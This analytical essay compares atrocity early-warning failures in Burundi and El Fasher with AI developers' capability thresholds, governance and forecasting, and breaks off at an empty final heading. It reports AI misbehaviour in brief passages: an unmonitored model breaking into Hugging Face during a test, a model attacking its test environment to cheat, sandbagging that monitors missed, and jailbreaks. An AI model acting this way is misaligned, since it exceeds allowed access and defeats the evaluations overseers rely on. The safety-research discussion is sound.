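Burundi's crisis began in April 2015, when the ruling party nominated President Pierre Nkurunziza for a third term that his opponents considered unconstitutional. Police fired on protesters, and a coup failed in May. By autumn, gunmen on both sides were carrying out assassinations.

The warnings became much more specific at the end of October. The president of Burundi's Senate told supporters to be ready to "go to work", a phrase that organisers of the Rwandan genocide had used to mean killing. Nkurunziza gave opponents until 7 November to hand in their weapons. On 5 November Crisis Group warned of possible mass atrocities, and four days later senior UN officials, including Adama Dieng, the special adviser on genocide prevention, briefed the Security Council.

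The Council responded on 12 November with a unanimous resolution that gave the Secretary-General 15 days to present options for a larger UN presence. It did not send troops or impose sanctions. President Obama recorded a message to Burundians, and on 23 November the United States put sanctions on four men, two from the government's side and two who had taken part in the coup. After attacks on military bases on 11 December, security forces killed many people in opposition districts of the capital. The African Union (AU) then authorised a force of 5,000 and gave Burundi four days to accept it. Burundi refused, and African leaders dropped the plan at the end of January.

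The mass killing that many people feared did not happen. Prosecutors at the International Criminal Court estimated that at least 1,200 people died between April 2015 and May 2017, and more than 400,000 fled. The outcome was terrible, but much less so than Rwanda's.

It is hard to say how much the warnings helped. Burundi's 2000 peace agreement had divided army posts between Hutu and Tutsi, which made it harder to use soldiers against one ethnic group. The opposition also included many Hutu, and Nkurunziza may never have planned a massacre. But the outside response was quick, and it showed individual leaders that foreign governments were watching them. The government faced few consequences for defying the AU, so the sanctions and publicity may have mattered more than the threat of troops.

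### El Fasher: eighteen months of warning

The Rapid Support Forces (RSF), the paramilitary group fighting Sudan's army, besieged El Fasher from spring 2024 and captured it on 26 October 2025. A UN fact-finding mission later concluded that the RSF's violence there amounted to war crimes and crimes against humanity and bore "the hallmarks of genocide", according to a statement by the Sudan Core Group, a group of governments that includes Britain.

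Britain had more responsibility than most countries because it leads the Security Council's work on Sudan. Much of what we know about its decisions comes from the House of Commons International Development Committee's *UK response to atrocity and conflict prevention* (2026), a transcript of evidence from campaigners, officials and a minister. One witness, Nathaniel Raymond, runs a Yale University laboratory that tracked the siege by satellite. The table combines this evidence with the British government's record.

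| Date | Warning or decision |
|---|---|
| April 2024 | Britain leads talks on a Security Council statement urging both sides to de-escalate |
| 15 May 2024 | Raymond gives the Foreign Office phone data linking RSF headquarters to Abu Dhabi |
| June 2024 | The Council adopts Britain's resolution 2736, calling for de-escalation in El Fasher |
| Autumn 2024 | The Foreign Office considers options for protecting civilians and takes the least ambitious |
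| November 2024 | Russia vetoes a resolution on protecting civilians by Britain and Sierra Leone |
| April 2025 | The RSF overruns Zamzam, a camp near El Fasher with at least 500,000 people, days before Britain co-hosts a conference on Sudan |
| 26 September 2025 | Raymond's team tells an officer at Britain's UN mission that the city is about to fall |
| Early October 2025 | Britain brings forward £10 million for humanitarian aid in Sudan |
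| 26 October 2025 | The RSF captures El Fasher |

Raymond's warnings were specific and timely. On 26 September his team reported that the RSF had vehicles in position to break through the last minefield. The team also drafted a cable for the officer to send to London, calling for plans in case of genocidal killing. Raymond believes the officer sent it but doesn't know. He also had access to government. *David Lammy ‘Could Have Prevented Genocidal Massacre in Sudan’*, an article by the left-wing news outlet Novara Media, reports two dozen private meetings between his team and the office of David Lammy, who was Foreign Secretary until September 2025.

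Raymond blames Britain's relationship with the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which he and many others accuse of arming the RSF. The UAE denies this. Raymond told MPs that Foreign Office staff had spoken of significant pressure from the UAE. *UK aid to Sudan*, an official review by Britain's aid watchdog, the Independent Commission for Aid Impact (ICAI), gives his account some support. In interviews for the review, which came out eleven days before the city fell, Foreign Office staff acknowledged that their approach to the Gulf states had to take account of trade, security cooperation and other interests.

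Baroness Chapman, who became minister for Africa in September 2025, doubted that the story was so simple. She had not yet read Raymond's written evidence, but she told the committee that about a dozen countries were interfering in Sudan and that those supplying drones could easily cut their links with Britain. Public criticism might then stop no drone deliveries and leave Britain unable to bring the parties together.

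Resolution 2736 is the best evidence that pressure could have worked. Raymond told MPs that, according to a confidential source, the UAE ordered the RSF to stop its assault when the Council passed the resolution. His team watched by satellite as the vehicles halted, and tens of thousands of people escaped. The attack resumed once the RSF and the UAE decided nobody would enforce the resolution. Satellite images show the pause, but Raymond's explanation for it depends on a source nobody else can check.

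### The least ambitious option

The Foreign Office's decision in autumn 2024 should be the clearest test of the two explanations, because officials had both a warning and a list of possible responses. Arab News' *UK rejected plans to help stop atrocities in Sudan, says report* (2025), which drew on reporting by The Guardian, says there were four options, including an international protection mechanism to prevent crimes against humanity and sexual violence.

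People who followed the decision closely explain it differently. Arab News reported that Britain chose the least ambitious option because of cuts to the aid budget. Kate Ferguson of Protection Approaches, a charity that works to prevent identity-based violence, told MPs that money was not the reason. She blamed the lack of any strategy for atrocity prevention and a reluctance among officials working on Sudan to treat prevention as a separate task. Raymond blames ministers' fear of upsetting the UAE. Chapman could not remember ministers ever rejecting the most ambitious option on Sudan, and asked whether officials had presented it to them in this case.

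Her question is crucial because the answer would show why the warning did not lead to action. Ministers may have seen all four options and decided not to act by choosing the weakest, or officials may have made that choice themselves without the warning reaching anyone who could act. Publishing the paper with a record of who approved it would largely settle which happened.

Officials' reluctance may also have weakened the warnings. Raymond said the Foreign Office told his team in 2024 to issue only one warning that the city was falling, and to wait until they were sure. Ferguson recalled similar advice not to "cry wolf". This was bad advice, even if it was meant to prevent warning fatigue. Woocher had written 17 years earlier that a single communication would almost never be enough. Also, by the time anyone is sure that a city is falling, few people can still get out. A whistleblower has also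 accused officials of banning the word "genocide" from internal risk assessments soon after the war began, according to a summary by the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2025), a project at a Norwegian university.

Yet Britain did respond to the growing danger. It fast-tracked the £10 million as conditions in North Darfur worsened, according to the government's account in ICAI's *Initial government update on UK aid to Sudan review* (2026). Britain could therefore move aid money within weeks, but the same warnings did not lead it to publicly threaten the RSF's backers with consequences, which would have risked an important relationship. This suggests that the main obstacle to making the threat was political, although a threat would also have been less certain to work than aid.

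### What Washington knew

In April 2024 the US ambassador to the UN, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, publicly warned that El Fasher was on the precipice of a large-scale massacre. On 7 January 2025 the State Department determined that the RSF had committed genocide in Darfur, and the Treasury sanctioned the group's leader and seven companies based in the UAE. Later that month two members of Congress said official briefings had confirmed that the UAE was still arming the RSF, despite assurances that it was not.

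The United States had stronger means of pressure than Britain, but neither the Biden nor the Trump administration used them fully. Biden named the UAE a "major defense partner" in autumn 2024. In September 2025, the Trump administration joined the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Egypt in proposing a three-month truce for all of Sudan. Including the UAE made sense if the UAE could restrain the RSF, but doing so also made public punishment of the UAE less likely. The RSF took El Fasher while the truce efforts were still going on.

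Inaction in Washington is hard to blame on a poor warning. The US government had already formally found that the group besieging the city had committed genocide. But that finding concerned past crimes, and no law required the government to respond to it in a particular way.

### How the United States chose countries

Obama had set up the Atrocities Prevention Board to stop such warnings from being overlooked. From 2012, officials from the State Department, the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other parts of government met on the board, usually once a month, under a White House chair. Intelligence analysts identified countries at risk, and the board decided which of them needed a closer study or a new plan. It worked mostly on countries that were not already taking up senior officials' time. One was Burundi, where American officials had been studying the danger before the 2015 crisis.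 The board had much less influence over Syria policy, which the president and his most senior advisers decided.

Trump's first administration renamed the board the Atrocity Early Warning Task Force, and Biden's called it the Atrocity Prevention Task Force. Under both names, it could recommend action but not order it. The Elie Wiesel Genocide and Atrocities Prevention Act, which became law in January 2019, required training for diplomats and regular reports to Congress.

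The Global Fragility Act, passed in December 2019, came closer to connecting a published ranking with a decision. It required the government to choose at least five countries or regions for ten-year plans to prevent conflict. The Early Warning Project's ranking was one of several lists the government had to consider, along with national security interests and the chance of making a difference. In April 2022 the Biden administration chose Haiti, Libya, Mozambique, Papua New Guinea and a group of five coastal West African countries: Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana, Guinea and Togo.

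The government's choices overlapped little with the top of the ranking. India was second in the edition available at the time, and Myanmar was 17th. Pakistan, Yemen, Myanmar, Ethiopia, India and Sudan all ranked in the top ten of the next edition, published that November, but none was on the government's list. The list also included none of the four countries where the project later recorded new mass killings between 2019 and 2023. In Sudan, the killing began a year after the government made its choices.

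There were good reasons for some of these omissions. The act concerned conflict and fragile states in general, and its plans needed a government willing to cooperate. India was very unlikely to accept an American programme to prevent mass killing, and Myanmar's junta was doing much of the killing itself. The West African countries were a sensible choice because armed groups were spreading towards them from Mali and Burkina Faso. But requiring cooperation tends to exclude countries where the government is the one threatening civilians. The act also did not require officials to explain why they had passed over a country near the top of the ranking.

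Much of this system disappeared in 2025. Trump's second administration closed the US Agency for International Development, which had paid for much prevention work. At the State Department, it closed the conflict bureau, which had supported the task force, and the office for war crimes issues. The two acts that these offices carried out remained law, but Congress had authorised the Global Fragility Act's main funds only up to 2024.

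Raymond nevertheless recommended the American approach to British MPs in June 2026. He said that after the Rwandan genocide, the State Department created a procedure for atrocity alerts, connected to the "dissent channel" that lets staff send a cable around their superiors. He wanted Britain to put senior officials' responsibilities into law, because "passion is no substitute for protocol". Recent American experience suggests that a protocol also won't work without staff to use it and leaders who want them to.

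### Who has to answer

The warnings that produced a decision usually went to someone with the power to make it, and asked for something that person could do.

| Warning | Recipient | Proposed action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda, January 1994 | UN peacekeeping department | Seize hidden weapons | Refused |
| Côte d'Ivoire, January 2011 | Security Council | Send 2,000 more peacekeepers | Approved that month |
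| Burundi, November 2015 | Security Council | Prepare a larger UN presence | Options due in 15 days |
| Myanmar, spring 2017 | UN leaders in Myanmar | Make contingency plans | No common strategy |
| El Fasher, September 2025 | Officer at Britain's UN mission | Plan for genocidal killing | Unclear whether ministers saw it |

Rwanda is the exception, and it shows that a well-written warning can still fail. Dallaire's cable had a recipient, a specific forecast and a proposed action, but his superiors could refuse it without telling the Security Council, and they did. If the rules had required them to forward any warning of mass extermination, the Council's members would at least have had to refuse openly.

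In Burundi, the 15-day deadline meant that somebody had to give an answer. A deadline works less well when the recipient can ignore it. In *The Humanitarian Situation in Sudan* (2025), a letter dated 1 September, the chair of the International Development Committee asked Lammy nine questions and requested a reply by the 15th. She complained that the committee had asked for regular updates and received none. None of her questions was about what Britain would do if El Fasher fell. Lammy moved to another post on 5 September, before the reply was due.

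Ferguson wants ministers to have a "duty to consider" serious warnings. They could still decide not to act, but they would have to make that decision themselves and take responsibility for it. Chapman thought such a duty could be good if officials used it judiciously. It would require little and would make warnings less likely to get no further than junior staff. But the response may still not be helpful. In Resolution 2736, the Security Council asked the Secretary-General for recommendations on protecting Sudanese civilians, and in October 2024 he told the Council that conditions were not right for a UN force.

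Bad timing can also keep a good warning from leading to action. In May 2024 Andrew Mitchell, then Britain's deputy foreign secretary, asked Ferguson and a colleague whom he should call about Sudan and what he should say. Ferguson recalled that the government announced a general election just as they sent the list. Election rules then stopped Mitchell from continuing several steps he had already started. Neither an unwilling minister nor impractical advice explains this case well.

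### Telling the two explanations apart

People often infer that a government lacked political will because it did nothing, then use that lack of will to explain why it did nothing. The explanation is then impossible to disprove. To test it, researchers would need to measure will separately and beforehand, for example from the government's trade with, and arms sales to, the perpetrators' backers, or from what ministers had said they would risk.

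They would also need to include warnings that worked, and warnings about places where no killing followed. Inquiries almost always start with a disaster, so they rarely find warnings that someone acted on. A better study would collect every warning that one foreign ministry received over ten years. Researchers who didn't know what happened next could grade each one for clarity, timing, recipient and proposed action. If better warnings led to more action among countries where the ministry had similar interests, Woocher and Meyer would have a strong case. If the ministry's interests predicted its response and the quality of the warning made no difference, political will would be the better explanation.

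Another test would be to compare how several governments responded to the same warning. Raymond's laboratory briefed both British and American officials, and diplomats from other Security Council members also followed the siege. If governments with few ties to the UAE responded much more strongly to the same information, the quality of that information could not explain the difference. Researchers would have to consider that these governments may also have less influence over the UAE, and so less reason to try to use it.

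Britain has since changed its system enough for a rough comparison. ICAI's July 2026 follow-up found that the Foreign Office had made a very senior official responsible for Sudan and was pursuing more of the options in its 2024 paper. Britain had also launched a coalition to prevent atrocities in Sudan, and the coalition had seven members by then. In June, when the RSF threatened the city of El Obeid, officials told MPs that early warnings had already led to specific instructions to British embassies. Chapman said Britain had publicly set out consequences at the UN the week before. Raymond welcomed the stronger warnings but noted that Britain had still not publicly criticised the UAE.

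We would expect this pattern if both explanations were partly right. Better procedures produced a faster response, but not the most politically awkward step. However, the procedures may not explain the difference, because the massacre in El Fasher had also made Sudan a higher priority and Britain had a new Foreign Secretary. The officials' messages to embassies and ministers about El Obeid would show which of these changes mattered.

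## How AI developers decide that a safety threshold has been reached

Nathaniel Raymond's team had no power to make the British government act on its warnings about El Fasher. An AI developer, by contrast, both tests its models for dangerous abilities and decides what to do about the results, so it can respond to a warning overnight. But it also has a reason to conclude that a model isn't dangerous, because it loses time and revenue if it finds that the model is.

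Many developers have slightly limited their own freedom by publishing safety frameworks for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day. These policies describe which abilities would make a model dangerous and what protections the developer would then add. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares the frameworks of 12 companies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. It finds that most of the frameworks set capability thresholds. Each threshold describes the abilities a model would need to pose a severe risk, and the developer compares a model's test results with that description.

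The frameworks cover only the most serious dangers. A model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon or break into critical computer systems. It could speed up AI research so much that new dangers appear faster than anyone can test for them. Developers could also lose control of a misaligned model, one that pursues goals they did not intend, and it might sabotage the tests meant to check its successors.

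The versions in use in late 2026 are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Version** | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| **Early signal** | Expected as well as observed progress | Automated test scores chosen in advance | "Early warning" tests |
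| **Who decides** | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal group | The company itself |
| **What follows** | Stronger protections, and delay in some circumstances | Safeguards before release, or during development at the highest level | A plan to protect the model from theft and misuse |

Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its framework, but still applied version 2 to a new model in September.

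### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one for AI that automates research. It has no separate threshold for cyberattacks.

Anthropic can reach the research threshold in two ways. The first is for its models to become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is for the company to "observe or expect" AI abilities to improve at twice the earlier rate. The second applies only if automation is plausibly a substantial cause of the doubling and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

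Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year, developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient. Together, these changes multiply a model's "effective compute" by nine. Two such years multiply it by 81 (9 × 9), so Anthropic would need growth of about 81 times in one year to reach the threshold. Growth of 18 times, twice the normal factor, would fall far short.

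Progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice as fast as the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. Suppose research became harder, so that people working without AI would make half as much progress as before, and AI tools brought them back to the old pace. The tools would have doubled the rate of progress, but Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold because progress would be no faster than before.

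No single test decides whether a model has reached a safety threshold. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give much detail about which evaluations would settle the question. Its earlier system was more mechanical. It tested models each time effective compute had grown fourfold, with an alarm set to go off while it thought the danger was still a sixfold increase away. This margin meant that a model just short of triggering the alarm could grow fourfold before its next test without reaching the danger. Anthropic dropped the sixfold margin in 2024 because it thought the science of testing was too immature to determine how large a margin should be.

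The word "expect" now serves part of the same purpose, because it lets Anthropic declare the threshold met before any model reaches it. Anthropic did this on 10 November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a company filing that based the decision on future models and the overall rate of progress, not on current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had published its assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called this conclusion uncertain. On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

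Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision on risk. They must then share the decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company. The board and the trust must also approve the decision if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway.

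Once Anthropic reaches the research threshold, it plans to log and analyse all critical AI development work, test its models' behaviour systematically, and pursue ambitious security projects. It must also commission an outside review of any risk report that covers a model at this threshold and omits important information from its public version. The reviewers see the confidential version and must not have a financial interest in the company.

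Reaching the threshold does not automatically stop development. Anthropic promises to delay mainly in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make that argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. In other cases, it says it would "strongly consider" a pause. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November.

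### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI tracks risks from biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. It defines harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the damage costs hundreds of billions of dollars. A model reaches the High level if it significantly increases existing risks of such harm, and the Critical level if it creates a new kind of danger.

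A model reaches the Critical threshold for cyberattacks if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown security flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems", or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if OpenAI can sustain five times its 2024 pace of progress for several months. Anthropic requires only a doubling. If progress at both companies tripled, Anthropic might declare its threshold crossed while OpenAI remained below its own, although the companies use different baselines and measures of progress.

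OpenAI tracks a danger in this way only if the danger can be measured. It puts some other abilities, including a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, in a lower category for further research. The Early Warning Project leaves out dangerous speech for a similar reason. Both may therefore miss something important because it is hard to measure.

OpenAI gathers evidence from two kinds of test. Automated tests have "indicative thresholds", scores that OpenAI chooses beforehand as a sign that a model may have reached a level. "Deep dives" are slower and more expensive, and may include attacks by human experts, laboratory studies or evaluations by outside organisations. Testers use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses dangerous requests, and give it the best available tools. Even so, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because users may later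 find better ways to draw them out.

OpenAI wants its tests to have high precision and high recall, which is another name for the hit rate. But a model's high score on a test doesn't by itself mean that the model has crossed a threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group considers all the evidence and can decide that the model has crossed the threshold, that it has not, or that a deeper investigation is needed. The group then recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders can accept or reject its advice. A committee of the board oversees the leaders' decisions.

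OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a model at the High level. At the Critical level it also requires them during development, and it must halt further development until it has specified what those safeguards must achieve. OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding.

### Google DeepMind's early-warning tests

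Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In the September 2025 version of its framework, a model reached the level for cyberattacks if it helped attackers enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. Testing alone can't establish this, because expected harm also depends on how many people would use the model for attacks and how well their targets could defend themselves.

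Alert thresholds have been central to Google DeepMind's system from the start. The company promised to run "early warning evaluations" often enough to have notice before a model reached a critical level (Google DeepMind, 2024). Passing an alert threshold triggers a plan to prevent theft of the model and misuse of its abilities.

In 2025, Google DeepMind found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks but had not reached the critical level. The company thought a later version might reach that level within months, so it sped up its work on protections. An alert set this low will produce more false alarms than the critical level would, but the response is mostly preparation, which takes few resources.

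Google DeepMind (2025) describes a broader assessment that combines these tests with a search for other risks and an explicit decision on whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In April 2026 the company added a second kind of threshold, the Tracked Capability Level, in some areas. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes this addition but calls the new governance section thin and notes that the company still relies on its own judgement with little outside accountability.

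### From a test result to a release

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at its Critical level. The decision came after another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nobody was monitoring that model because the company had underestimated what it could do.

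| Date in 2026 | Finding or decision |
|---|---|
| 6 August | OpenAI concludes that it cannot rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra |
| 7 August | It announces this and pauses work on Astra that does not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | It says it is rewriting its framework |
| 28 August | It restarts a large training run that it had paused |
| 1 September | It announces that Astra is at the Critical level and that its safeguards are good enough for release |
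| 3 September | It releases Astra |

The August announcement, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), relied on several days of test results and expert assessments. OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the threshold, but did not yet claim that it had. This uncertainty served as an alert, and was enough to justify isolated testing, limits on network access and monitoring of everything Astra did with tools while the company looked for better evidence.

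OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. This score has two weaknesses as evidence of whether Astra reached the Critical threshold. The flaws were public, so Astra might have seen the answers in its training data. The threshold also concerns *unknown* flaws, which ExploitBench doesn't require a model to find.

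OpenAI dealt with the first weakness by building a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra took control of the target much more often than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and with much less computation. It also used two previously unknown flaws. When experts then tested it against a well-defended browser and operating system, Astra found new flaws in both. It built one attack that escaped the browser's protections when someone opened a web page, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of the computer.

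These results are much closer to the wording of the threshold, but the threshold refers to "many" critical systems, while the announcement describes successes against one browser engine, one browser and one operating system. OpenAI had to judge whether a model that could do this could also break into many other systems. Inferring that it could was reasonable and cautious, but OpenAI could not have drawn that inference automatically from a score.

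OpenAI then had to judge its safeguards separately. In tests with prompts designed to get around its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful requests for help with hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one in twelve, so OpenAI added programs that screen requests and restricted the most advanced hacking abilities to selected users. It also gave both models very hard tasks in a simulated setting where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Six days after release, OpenAI added a note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautioning that a lack of failures in such tests does not show that a model is reliable elsewhere.

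Constantin reports that the new monitoring of training increased the computing required by about 20%. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and delayed certain larger runs for longer, while continuing smaller-scale work under stricter controls.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when researchers told Astra to sandbag, or do badly on evaluations on purpose, it could do so without the monitors noticing. This weakens any test-based finding that a model is below a threshold, which is the finding that lets a developer carry on as before. Because a model can't fake a working attack, the result doesn't cast doubt on the finding that Astra had reached the Critical level.

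### Ability, probability or overall judgement

As Astra's case shows, the main attraction of a capability threshold is that a developer can test for it before anyone gets hurt. The developer doesn't need to know how many criminals would use the model. Staff can prepare safeguards for a particular ability, and outsiders can repeat the tests if they have access. Among the ways of deciding when to respond to atrocity risk, a capability threshold is most like a trigger fixed in advance, such as the river level that releases aid money in Bangladesh. But the Bangladesh fund pays out without further discussion, whereas OpenAI's advisory group weighs test scores alongside other evidence, much as UN analysts weigh the indicators on their checklist.

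A developer could instead state how much risk is too much. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed this in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). For example, a company might promise that its model would add no more than a set number of percentage points to the yearly chance of a cyberattack over a certain size.

To see how this differs from a capability threshold, suppose that *n* groups a year would try to use a model to make a biological weapon. The model would raise each group's chance of success by *u* if nothing stopped them, and safeguards stop a share *s* of attempts. If the probabilities are small, then

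added risk per year ≈ *n* × *u* × (1 − *s*).

In an example with invented numbers, 10 groups would try, the model raises each group's chance of success by 1 percentage point (*u*), and safeguards stop 99% of attempts. The added risk is then 0.1% a year. If 100 groups would try, the added risk is 1%. A capability threshold would not reflect this tenfold difference because it takes account only of *u*, and the model and its test results are the same in both cases. To bring the risk back to 0.1%, the safeguards would have to stop 99.9% of attempts.

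The best argument for a risk threshold is therefore that it limits what people actually care about. It also lets a developer apply one standard to very different dangers and get credit for good safeguards. Aviation regulators already work this way, advising that a catastrophic failure of an airliner system should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. A risk threshold is most like a rule to act when the Early Warning Project's estimate for a country passes 5%, and like that rule, it is only as good as the estimate. Aircraft engineers can calculate failure rates from long experience with components, but nobody has comparable data on *n*.

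Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung accepted this. They recommended that companies first decide how much risk to tolerate, then use that figure to set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds for decisions. In the formula, this means fixing the added risk, estimating *n* and *s*, and solving for *u*. If risk estimates became more reliable, companies could use them more directly.

Developers have adopted only part of the proposal. Google DeepMind now decides explicitly whether a risk is acceptable, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties and is separate from its Preparedness Framework, has sections on "risk tiers" and on accepting risk. But neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives a maximum probability of harm. OpenAI's definition of severe harm gives only the rough size of the loss, which is *L* in the break-even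 formula for atrocity prevention.

Anthropic relies most on a third approach, an overall judgement that its experts set out and defend in a risk report every three to six months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes eight main claims in its argument about misaligned AI. These include that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that the company has considered the right threats. The report also includes a review in which Claude, Anthropic's own model, assesses the argument.

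Making an overall judgement is like using an expert watchlist with written explanations, or the US government's atrocity assessments. Its main advantage is that experts can use any evidence, including kinds that nobody thought of when writing the policy. Anthropic found that a specific list of controls for future models was too rigid, and that its most accurate tests changed too often to specify in advance. An overall judgement can also account for how different factors combine. For example, a model with moderate hacking ability may be more worrying if it also has access to the company's own security systems.

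The disadvantage is that outsiders can't easily tell how close a developer is to changing its mind. The headings of Anthropic's argument use phrases such as "unlikely", "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The Good Judgment Project's forecasts showed that such categories lose the most accuracy when probabilities are very small, as the probability of a catastrophe probably would be. "Very unlikely" could mean one in twenty or one in ten thousand, and a reader might find only the smaller risk acceptable.

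### What the law requires

Governments have begun to require thresholds but have mostly let developers choose them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, how they assess whether a model has reached them, and how they respond if it has. The law defines catastrophe to include much smaller harms than OpenAI's definition does, including a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach.

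The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more detailed. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Signatories define measurable risk tiers, normally based on a model's abilities, with at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. Adding estimates of the probability of harm, as Koessler and colleagues suggested, is optional. Signatories must include a safety margin, estimate when they will reach the next tier, and go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable.

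These rules have already widened what some developers assess. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its Preparedness Framework in 2025 because the danger did not fit its definition of severe harm, but the EU code requires signatories to consider harmful manipulation. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026), published in May to explain how the company meets the Californian and European rules, includes risk tiers for manipulation.

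California also requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A developer can change its framework, but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of any important change. The law makes a company's own threshold enforceable without specifying how high it should be.

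## Can AI thresholds be calibrated, and how cautious should they be?

How high a developer should set its threshold depends partly on how well anyone can estimate the risk. Atrocity forecasters can learn from about a hundred past onsets but still can't tell from one edition of a ranking whether its probabilities are right. AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes. Anthropic acknowledges in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) that nobody can base an estimate of the risk from AI-assisted weapons on solid real-world statistics.

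### Probabilities that nobody can check

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports how 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters rated the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3% a year. It rose to 1.5% if large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

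It will take a very long time for experience to show which figure is closer to the truth. At a risk of 0.3% a year, the chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 97%, and at 1.5% it is still 86%. Nearly 250 years would have to pass without such an epidemic before that record was twenty times as likely at the lower figure as at the higher one.

### Forecasts that people can score

Forecasts of nearer events are easier to check. Most of the experts in that survey expected the abilities to arrive between 2030 and 2040. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model could already match a group of top virologists on the troubleshooting test, at least four years earlier than those experts had forecast.

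A later group of forecasters made the opposite mistake. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of an experiment in which novices attempted three laboratory tasks needed to reconstruct a virus. Thirty of the 77 were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts.

| Novices completing all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
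|---|---|---|
| Median virologist's forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster's forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, whole group | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work but made the worst forecasts, though this could be chance because there were only 17 of them. Together, the two surveys suggest that experts underestimated how soon AI would pass tests and overestimated how much it would help people in a laboratory. Basing a threshold only on test scores could easily lead to the same overestimate.

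After learning the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said it would rise to 0.7% if a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and only 5% without it. A developer could therefore set a threshold as a trial result and know roughly how much risk forecasters would attach to it. The forecasters would still be guessing how likely success in the laboratory is to lead to an outbreak, and nobody can score that guess.

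Developers could also forecast smaller incidents. During testing of OpenAI's ChatGPT agent in 2025, the UK AI Security Institute found seven "universal" attacks, which reliably get around a model's safeguards. Developers could predict how many such attacks outsiders will find in the next version and soon learn whether they were right. But a forecaster who is good at predicting these attacks may still be bad at predicting epidemics.

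### What novices could do with AI

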